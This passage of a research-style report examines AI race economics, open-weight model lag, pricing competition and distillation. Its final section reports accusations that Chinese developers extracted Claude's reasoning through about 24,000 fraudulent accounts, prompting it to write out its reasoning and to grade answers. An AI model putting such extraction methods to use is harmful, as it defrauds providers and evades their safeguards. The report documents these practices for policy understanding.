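The rise in the hurdle depends partly on how Gan counts danger. He assumes that a new laboratory takes over part of a fixed total, so four laboratories moving at a given pace are no more dangerous than three. If each laboratory instead remains as dangerous when others join, his formula gives a hurdle of about 7.5% for two laboratories, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Individual laboratories might then slow down a little as the field grows beyond three. But in Gan's calculations for one to five laboratories, the total risk still increases,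 because a catastrophe could start in more places.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach the same conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Gan's new laboratories bring their own computing power, but in this model firms share a fixed pool of resources, and each splits its part between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

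They also find that below a critical number of firms, a firm can expect to gain from being the one to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Above that number, firms race even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

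The critical number also determines how extra resources affect safety. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but above the critical number it makes AGI more dangerous. The model has no public baseline, but if free access to a strong public AI model works like extra resources for developers, the same baseline could make a race among a few firms safer and a crowded race more dangerous.

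Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include a public competitor in their model and find that cautious public entry can improve matters in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more careful too. A public advisor from such a project might therefore slow the race even though it adds a competitor, but one from a company that was itself racing would not.

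### The baseline as a competitor

Even a leader with no close rival may care how good the public model is, because it loses some customers to the public model. *Racing to Ruin* analyzes a related case, in which two companies earn profits while they develop AI, and further development risks a disaster that would end all profits. A company continues as long as a small advance would raise its profits, in percentage terms, by more than it raises the risk of losing them. The paper assumes that a more advanced rival never reduces this percentage gain, so a company whose rival has stopped will develop its AI at least as far as a monopolist would.

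In the paper's leading example, companies divide a prize according to their technology. A company with 90% of the market can win new customers only from the remaining 10%. If a better public model cuts its share to 60%, the company can compete for four times as many customers, and the same advance raises its profits by four times as large a percentage. So the better the baseline, the more the leader gains from moving ahead of it.

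This counts against the idea that a strong baseline would calm the leader. But it assumes that a better rival reduces the leader's profits by different proportions at different levels of technology, which may be false. If the proportion were the same at every level, the leader's percentage gain from an advance would not change. The model also treats development as free, when it is extremely expensive in practice. A company that can charge little more than the price of a free model may be unable to pay for the next advance.

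In Bostrom's account of openness, developers invest partly because they hope for monopoly profits, so a rule that forced them to share could reduce their research spending. But sharing also saves them from duplicating each other's work, and he concludes that the overall effect on the speed of progress depends on the circumstances and the kind of openness.

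## Who supplies the public baseline, and how far behind the frontier is it?

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) explains why some companies choose to give away models that were expensive to train. In the paper's game, each developer cares only about its distance from its best rival. The leader wants to be as far ahead as possible, and everyone else wants to trail the leader by as little as possible.

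Each developer i starts at a position dᵢ, which stands for its scientific progress. If it publishes its model, it gains δᵢ, because outsiders fix bugs and build improvements, and a better reputation helps it recruit. Each rival j also gains Δᵢⱼ, because it can study the model and build on it. If all the others keep their models closed, a developer has reason to publish when

max(dⱼ + Δᵢⱼ) − max(dⱼ) ≤ δᵢ

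where both maxima are taken over its rivals. The left side is how much the release improves the position of the best rival, who may be a different company after the release than before it.

### An example with three firms

Suppose firm A is at 100, B at 90 and C at 80, and each would gain 3 points by publishing. Suppose also that a strong model helps weak firms a lot, while a weak model does little for strong ones. With invented numbers for these gains, the condition gives:

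| Firm that publishes | Gains to its rivals | Best rival's position | Rise | Worth publishing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B gains 6, C gains 10 | 90 → 96 | 6 | No |
| B | A gains 1, C gains 6 | 100 → 101 | 1 | Yes |
| C | A gains 0, B gains 1 | 100 → 100 | 0 | Yes |

If B and C both publish, A stands at 101, B at 94 and C at 89, and none of them would gain by changing its choice. A leads by 7 points, and would lead by only 4 if it published too. C measures itself against A, so when the others stay closed, C could raise B by as much as 13 points before publishing left C worse off.

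So only the firms that are behind supply the baseline. But this depends on the size of the gains, and Mladenovic and colleagues do not prove that leaders always stay closed. If A's model were worth only 2 points to each of its rivals, A would publish as well. If B's release were worth 4 points to A, B would keep its model private. A could gain that much if B had found a better training method, since a leader with more computing power might get more out of the method than B does.

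Leading developers sometimes publish the weights of weaker models. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks maintained by the research group Epoch AI, gpt-oss-120b scored 141 and GPT-5 scored 150. Anyone could already download Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which scored 146, so by this measure gpt-oss-120b added little to what OpenAI's rivals could use.

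### Commercial and political reasons

The game counts scientific progress but not money. Many publishers make their money from other products and services, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. IBM sells consulting and software around its open models, Nvidia hopes its models will help it sell more chips, and Alibaba and Google use theirs to attract cloud customers. China's government sees open-weight models as a way to lead the world in AI by 2030 and backs several developers through a state fund of about $8 billion.

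RedMonk found that nearly all of the largest and strongest open-weight models were Chinese, which makes the baseline politically fragile. In July 2026, the White House accused Chinese companies of illicitly copying American models and hinted at banning American firms from using Chinese models. Within days, 235 companies signed a letter against restricting open models.

Suppliers may also become less generous as they approach the frontier, because their releases then help the leader more. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, set stricter licence terms for its Kimi K3 model than for Kimi K2. Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest recent model but not of a much smaller one. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not of Muse Spark, which was within three points of the leader on Epoch's index. These cases fit the game, but RedMonk has a simpler explanation for such moves, which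 is that companies often have no clear way to recover the cost of models they give away.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch's Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026:

1. They found the open-weight model with the highest score on the index that day.
2. They resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time, to see how uncertain the scores were.
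3. They looked back for the latest date on which the open-weight model could plausibly have matched the best model then available. It qualified if it won in at least 5% of the samples.
4. The time since that date was the lag for that day.

The average lag was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The test is lenient, since a model can lose 95% of the comparisons and still count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months.

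The lag is different for computer intrusion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it in July 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the short tasks more weight because it has few simulated attacks. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

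Later estimates disagree on whether the gap is still narrowing. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, based its estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's. For the most recent estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) identified the first public closed model to reach the score of the best open-weight one.

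| Estimate | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Computer intrusion | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Computer intrusion | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General capability | 93 days |

In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the shrinking gap between the public baseline and the frontier on one popular index. The line reached zero on 3 December, the day Raschka published. Dborin did not trust this projection, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout.

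### What the lag misses

These lags measure how long ago the frontier was where open-weight models are now, not how long open-weight models will take to reach today's frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because nothing better had replaced it. AISI likewise warned that its result did not predict when open-weight models would match GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, two closed models from April 2026 with unusually large gains in cyber capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October scored 160 on the cyber index, still below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165.

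Edwards and Emberson think their estimate may be too low for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public tests. Leading companies also do not always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the index shows.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits a particular era, so one fixed set is a poor guide to how the gap has changed. Once the best models answer nearly everything on an old test correctly, a weaker model can seem to catch up only because their scores can't rise much further. Ordinary work may be a more reliable test. When Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, no model met its standards reliably, but the open-weight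 ones struggled even with well-defined tasks that suited the leading closed models.

A downloadable model also adds less to the public baseline if most people cannot run it. Mozilla's suggested set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips, so most people would have to use such a model through a hosting company, which charges money and can cut off access. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it. However, the lags leave out free chatbots, which may be better than anything a household could run.

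RedMonk argues that users mainly need a model that is good enough. It thinks the best closed models reached that level in November 2025 and open-weight models reached it between April and July 2026, so people who need nothing better have lost little by waiting.

### Margin equals rate times lag

Suppose the frontier gains r points a year, and the baseline follows the same path L years later. The baseline today is where the frontier was L years ago, and the frontier has gained r × L points since then. So, when progress is steady:

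private margin = rate of progress × lag

On Epoch's index, the best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 169 in October 2026, or a little over 15 points a year. At that rate, a four-month lag gives a margin of about 5 points.

Edwards and Emberson measured an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. This differs from the rule's result mainly because the rule used the four-month lag from the lenient test, whereas the 8 points are the plain difference between the best scores. With the six-month lag from the stricter test, the rule gives 7.5 points, which is inside the interval.

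The margin can be wider in a field that moves faster. In October, the best closed models scored 171 on the cyber index, 11 points above the best open-weight model. With a lag of six to seven months, this gap implies progress of about 20 points a year, although Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores are based on only a few tests.

Under this rule, the margin narrows if open-weight developers follow more closely or if the frontier slows down. If the frontier slowed to half its speed and the lag stayed at four months, the margin on the general index would fall from 5 points to 2.5 with no extra effort from open-weight developers.

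### Why the gap stays open

The public baseline has risen quickly but has not caught up with the frontier. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how this can happen in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so a given amount of money buys a more capable model each year. This has an "access effect", where more developers can afford to reach any given level of capability, and a "performance effect", where each developer can reach a higher level with the same budget. The developers with the most money also benefit, so they tend to find new capabilities first.

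Suppose every tenfold increase in effective computing power adds 10 points of capability. One developer spends $10 million and reaches 70, and another spends $1 billion and reaches 90. If the same money later buys ten times as much effective computing power, the small developer reaches 80, which used to cost $100 million. But the large one reaches 100, so the margin is still 20.

If efficiency triples every year, the small developer would need about four years to reach 90 on its old budget through efficiency alone, since that takes a hundredfold improvement. The measured lag is only months, so the companies behind must also be catching up in other ways. Some spend far more than a hundredth of what the leaders do, they can read published research, and some may train on the outputs of stronger models (distillation).

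Epoch estimates how much less training computation later developers need to match an older model. These estimates are uncertain, and they combine the effects of better methods and any distillation.

| Older model | Later open-weight model | Time between them | Index scores | Training computation of the later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V3 | 21 months | 126 and 133 | About a sixth |
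| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 5 months | 142 and 146 | About a seventh |

The price of using a model can fall even faster. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, or 60% less. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, or 98% less. These are list prices, which depend on how much profit each company wants as well as on its costs, and two pairs are too few to give a reliable annual rate.

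The lag could still grow. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Chinese models might fall nine months behind, because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation. Raschka's figure of 93 days suggests that the lag had not yet grown that long by early December. At 15 points a year, a nine-month lag would mean a margin of about 11 points.

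## Does a strong free model push competition above it?

A lead over the public baseline earns a company money only if customers will pay for the difference. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, modeled firms whose products differ only in quality. Buyers in the model agree on which product is better, but richer buyers will pay more for it.

A simplified version of their model covers the case where one product is free. Suppose a buyer values quality at θ dollars per point per month. The free product has quality f, and a company sells a better one of quality q. Switching gives the buyer q − f extra points, so the most the buyer will pay is

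θ(q − f)

In this example, the paid product's capability is 100 and θ is spread evenly across buyers from $0 to $2. If the free product is at 80, the buyer with the highest θ will pay up to $40 a month. The company earns the most by charging $20, when half of all buyers pay and it makes $10 per potential buyer. At $10 or $30 it would make $7.50. If the free product rises to 95, the best price is $5 and the company makes $2.50. At 100, nobody pays, so a company that doesn't improve its product loses all its revenue once the free one catches up.

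It doesn't follow that a better free product gives the company more to gain from research. Suppose the company could raise its own quality to 120:

| Free product | Earnings at 100 | Earnings at 120 | Gain from improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| 95 | $2.50 | $12.50 | $10 |
| 100 | $0 | $10 | $10 |

The gain is $10 in every row, because the free product takes the same amount from the old product as from the new one. But with the free product at 80, the company could stop research and still make money from its old product, whereas at 100 it must improve or close.

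Shaked and Sutton's original model has two firms that charge for their products instead of one, and each chooses its quality before setting its price. By their formulas, raising the weaker firm's quality from 80 to 95 also cuts the stronger firm's revenue by three quarters. At equal quality a price war leaves both firms with nothing, and both earn more as the gap widens, so the second firm keeps its quality below the first's. A company that gives its model away to sell chips or cloud services doesn't have this reason to limit its model's quality.

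They also find that if three or more firms enter, at least two choose the highest possible quality and no firm makes a profit. Several AI companies competing at the frontier could therefore eliminate each other's profits even without a free model.

### The profits a company already has

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether competition makes firms invent more. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, trace much of the debate to Kenneth Arrow, who in 1962 compared a monopolist with a firm in a competitive industry. Suppose an invention would give either firm a profit of $20. The monopolist already makes a profit of $10, so it gains $10, while the competitive firm makes no profit and gains the full $20. Economists call this the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit replaces the profit it already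 had.

Gilbert and Newbery pointed out in 1982 that a monopolist may also invent to keep others out. If it earns $10 alone, and it and a newcomer would earn $3 each, the newcomer would gain $3 by entering and the monopolist would lose $7, so the monopolist would pay more for the invention.

A strong free model cuts a company's existing profits. By Arrow's reasoning, this should push the company to innovate, provided that its next product's profits survive. In the table, raising the free model from 80 to 95 cuts the profits of both the current and next products by $7.50, so the gain from improving stays at $10. If the next product instead does work that the free model cannot do at all, it still earns $20, and the gain from improving rises to $17.50. When the free model improves, a company therefore has more reason to race if it expects to sell a new kind of product than if it expects to sell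 a slightly better chatbot.

Faster progress by the free model has the opposite effect, because it makes a jump in capability worth less to the company. Suppose the company jumps from 100 to 120 and then stops, while the free product climbs from 80 by 5 points a month. The company earns $90 per potential buyer over the eight months before the free product catches up, compared with $25 over four months if it had stayed at 100, so the jump is worth $65. If the free product climbs by 10 points a month instead, the jump is worth $35.

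### The inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, put the two forces into one model. Each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. Competition reduces the profits of level firms, and a firm that gets a step ahead escapes this, so fiercer competition makes level firms do more research. A firm that is behind earns nothing and can gain at most a level firm's profit by catching up. Fiercer competition reduces that profit, so the firm that is behind does less research.

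Let c measure competition as the share of a leader's profit that a level firm fails to earn. It runs from 0.5, when level firms collude and split the profit, to 1, when they undercut each other until neither earns anything. Let π be the leader's profit and h the rate at which a laggard catches up just by copying. The research rates are:

- Level firm: n = √(h² + 2cπ) − h
- Laggard: √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n

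With π = 0.5 and h = 0.3, these formulas and the paper's formula for the total give:

| Competition (c) | Research by each level firm | Research by a laggard | Average innovation in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.785 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.790 |

As competition increases, average innovation rises and then falls, in an inverted U. When competition is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead of a level rival, and the discouraged laggard is slow to catch up, so the industry spends more of its time with one firm ahead and little innovation.

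A firm that is already a step ahead does no research in this model, because if it advanced again, the laggard would automatically copy its previous step. So the result fits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google competing with each other better than it fits any of them trying to stay ahead of a free model. A free model still limits what they could charge even if they colluded, which pushes c towards 1. But it also limits what a company could charge after pulling ahead, which lowers π. In the middle row, halving π cuts a level firm's research from 0.62 to 0.38.

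Aghion and colleagues studied 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were, and innovation by its patents, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited. Patenting rose as margins shrank to about 5% of sales and fell when they shrank further. Because innovation might reduce competition and so widen margins, the researchers also used changes in competition that came from outside the industry, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market. Patenting still rose and then fell as margins shrank. The curve was steeper in industries whose firms were closer in productivity, as the model predicts.

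Later studies disagree about how general this is. Hashmi's *Competition and Innovation* (2013) found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. Griffith and Van Reenen list supporting evidence from France, Switzerland and the Netherlands, and contrary evidence from Sweden and Japan. They also list a Spanish study in which competition raised innovation, perhaps because weak firms had to innovate or go bankrupt. They conclude that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well" and that competition helps innovation more often than it hurts. Their assessment is not fully independent, since Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper.

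Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, reanalysed the original data with a different kind of curve. He put the probability of a rise followed by a fall above 99%, but this estimate relies on the original paper's assumption that the curve has the same shape in every industry. He also worried that profit margins and patents are poor measures of competition and innovation. None of these industries had a rival whose product was free, so the studies don't show whether a free AI model would have the same effect as ordinary competition.

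### After DeepSeek R1

The closest thing to a test came on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many reasoning tests. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' answers. A week later, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% in a day, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion. Many investors apparently feared that cheap models would reduce demand for chips.

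Leaders of the top companies said the opposite. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 on social media, promised much better models and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. This is almost exactly what "escape competition" predicts. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it.

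Later events favoured the companies. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026), use of both open and closed models grew, demand for computing power did not fall, and American laboratories published open-weight models of their own. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that they planned to spend about $725 billion that year.

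Company revenues also grew. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) put Anthropic's figure at more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, citing one unnamed person. This growth is consistent with the pricing model if the number of buyers, or the value they put on each point, grew faster than the margin shrank.

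It is much harder to show that R1 caused any of it. Microsoft had announced on 3 January, before R1 came out, that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that fiscal year. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January and let free users try it, but it had said in December that the model would come out around then. A leaked Google memo from 2023 had already warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open models (Nagle and Yue, 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*).

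Capital spending is also a poor measure of competition above the baseline. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to other companies, including those that run open-weight models, so they would need more data centres if AI use grew, even if every customer chose a free model. Their capital spending also includes investment unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

The companies were also competing with each other. In Gan's model, for instance, laboratories compete even without a public baseline. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2025 without R1, so Altman's promise is the most direct evidence that a free model sped anything up. But he made it publicly and had investors to reassure.

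R1's release is better evidence against the claim that a free model ends competition above it. R1 was close to the frontier when it arrived, and the leading companies kept spending on better models and selling them. But a model that trails the frontier by a few months is a weaker test of that claim than a public advisor that nobody expects to surpass.

### Who pays for closed models

To see whether customers really pay for the margin, Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many different AI models and pay for each one. They had daily data from May to September 2025:

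| | Open models, compared with closed ones |
|---|---|
| Share of tokens (the units of text that models process) | 21% |
| Share of revenue | 4% |
| Average price, weighted by use | 16% of the closed price |
| Score on a test of graduate-level science | 90% of the closed score |

In the week of 14 September, Anthropic took in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek, the highest-earning open developer, took in $76,000. Open models are cheap because anyone can host them. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5.

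The pricing model can explain a high price for a small lead if some buyers value the extra points highly enough. It cannot explain Nagle and Yue's finding that many customers paid for a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. When q is below f, θ(q − f) is negative, so nobody should pay extra. If all these customers had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. Scaled up to the whole market, the savings would have been about $24.8 billion in 2025, though other ways of scaling up gave $20 billion to $48 billion. These totals are rough because OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market.

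One explanation is that the benchmarks don't measure everything customers pay for. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of the leading models' most impressive improvements do not show up on public benchmarks. If so, their lead over free models is larger than measured, and companies have good reason to keep extending it.

Customers may instead stay with closed models because of switching costs, trust in a brand or reluctance to use foreign models, as Nagle and Yue suggest, but their data cannot separate these from unmeasured quality. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* cites customers' willingness to pay several times the open price as a sign that switching is costly. But customers would also pay that much if the closed models were better in ways nobody had measured. If customers stay for reasons other than quality, a company can fall behind for a while without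 losing them, so a strong free model puts less pressure on it to race.

### The balance in 2026

The split on OpenRouter has since reversed. In a 2026 snapshot, open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens and closed models had 30.9%, according to Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Tunguz, a technology investor, points out that OpenRouter's users are not typical of all customers because they can switch quickly and compare prices every day.

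He gives no revenue figures, but if open models still cost 16% as much as closed ones, their 69.1% of tokens would bring in roughly 26% of revenue. (The same calculation for 2025 gives 3.9%, close to the 4.2% that Nagle and Yue found.) Closed models would then earn about three quarters of the revenue from less than a third of the tokens. Customers probably send routine work to cheap models and keep the expensive ones for harder jobs, in which case they would be paying the higher price for capability above the baseline.

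The 16% is probably out of date, however. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it charged about as much as the leading closed developers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* found that K3 offered no clear saving after accounting for its speed and the number of tokens it used. Few customers can run such a model themselves, so most have to pay for hosting. If hosting costs a customer m dollars a month, the most that customer will pay for a better model becomes θ(q − f) + m. With q = 100, f = 95 and m = $8, the keenest buyer in the earlier example would pay $18 instead of $10. The seller's own running costs offset some of this increase, but a company with a small lead is in less danger than the simple formula implies.

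Companies can also avoid competing directly with a free model by specializing. A company that is best at legal work, for example, can charge lawyers for it without being ahead in general. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers have converged in overall performance while keeping different strengths, and that customers use a wider variety of models even as the frontier becomes more crowded. It cautions that cause and effect are hard to separate because competition and model development affect each other.

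Recent launches fit this pattern. According to PYMNTS, a trade publication, OpenAI claims that its GPT-6.2 Astra does legal work better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a sixth of the cost. Google charges less than half the usual frontier price for Gemini 4 Neon, which leads the benchmarks for law and tax. All three companies sell closed models, and they are competing on price as well as quality.

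Interconnects expects the leading laboratories to settle into an oligopoly like today's cloud computing market, and open models to create more total value but spread it across many firms. How fast such an oligopoly would develop AI depends on how hard its members compete. In the example from Aghion and colleagues' model, equally advanced firms each do 0.47 units of research if they split the profits and 0.74 if they undercut each other.

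## Can those behind catch up by training on a public model's answers?

A good free model competes with companies that sell AI, but it also gives them a source of training data. In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. If rivals can do the same with a public model, they can build some of its ability into their own models.

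### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then choosing one. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from the correct answer. Training tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible. In the form that *KDExplainer* (2021) uses, it is

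loss = α × (−ln s₁) + (1 − α) × Σ tᵢ ln(tᵢ/sᵢ)

where tᵢ and sᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to option i, option 1 is the correct answer, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term falls as the student grows more confident in the correct answer. The second is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

Suppose the question is the capital of Australia, and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 9% and Melbourne 1%. Two students both give Canberra 60% but differ on the wrong answers:

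| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | First term | Second term | Loss at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 60% | 36% | 4% | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Student B | 60% | 4% | 36% | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The correct answer alone cannot separate these students. The teacher's probabilities favour A because they also show that Sydney is a more tempting mistake than Melbourne. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) makes the same point about images. If a teacher gives two labels high probabilities, the picture probably lies near the boundary between them.

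Trained models often put almost all the probability on one option, which hides this information. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divide the model's raw scores by a "temperature" before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 2 turns the teacher's 90%, 9% and 1% into about 70%, 22% and 7%.

A company copying a rival's model usually has only text to work with. As Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, commercial services don't expose the probabilities that the original method needs. The student model instead treats whatever the teacher wrote as the correct answer. The company could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, but "Melbourne" would turn up only about once in a hundred answers.

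Answers that include their reasoning make up for some of this loss. A one-word answer gives the student one token to imitate, while a 5,000-token solution gives it 5,000, including the intermediate steps. Anthropic calls transcripts of its Claude models' reasoning the most valuable data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

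### How much ability the student gains

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that early attempts to copy ChatGPT improved open models' style and ability to follow instructions, but did much less for their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble seeing the gap between the imitations and ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that a company could protect its advantage by pre-training a stronger base model, but that a rival with an equally good base model could easily mimic the rest of its model's behavior.

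Reasoning models gave students more to copy. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on worked solutions from R1, using 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the results for students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
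|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within 3 to 10 points of R1 on every test. The smallest still did well on MATH, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The data would also be cheap, at $60,000 for 4 billion tokens, assuming a price of $15 per million.

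These scores do not show how much the students gained, because the comparison leaves out their scores before distillation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on five sets of maths problems, before and after training them on a teacher's worked reasoning, and in most cases the training made them worse. Both results can be right, since Lambert says that outputs from some teachers unexpectedly harm the student.

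*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) does count the starting point, by measuring the share of the gap that the student closes:

(student after training − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

If a student's score rises from 40 to 70 and its teacher scores 80, the student has closed 75% of the gap. In the paper's experiment, a student with under a billion parameters, trained to summarise text, closed 92% of the gap in the length of its summaries but only 12% in their faithfulness to the source. Style was again easier to copy than substance, although results from such a small student are weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve.

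A student model has to be large enough to follow the teacher's steps. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gave students the first part of a correct line of reasoning and measured how often they could finish it. The average was 71% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 85% for one with 1.7 billion and 92% for one with 4 billion. Most of the improvement came on the lines of reasoning that the smallest student struggled to finish, where the success rate rose from 48% to 85%.

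Epoch tentatively guesses that a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can use distillation to make its disadvantage several times smaller, but not to remove it. It also warns that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use.

### The accusations

OpenAI accused DeepSeek in 2025 of distilling its models, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) recalls, and repeated the charge in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said that Chinese developers had moved beyond extracting reasoning to pipelines that also clean the data and train on preferences.

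Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces worked solutions for a student model to imitate. Others had Claude grade answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax, one of the three developers, moved almost half its traffic to it within a day.

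Anthropic's September report named seven developers and gave much larger numbers, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarises:

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
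| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Accused again |

The September report also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude.

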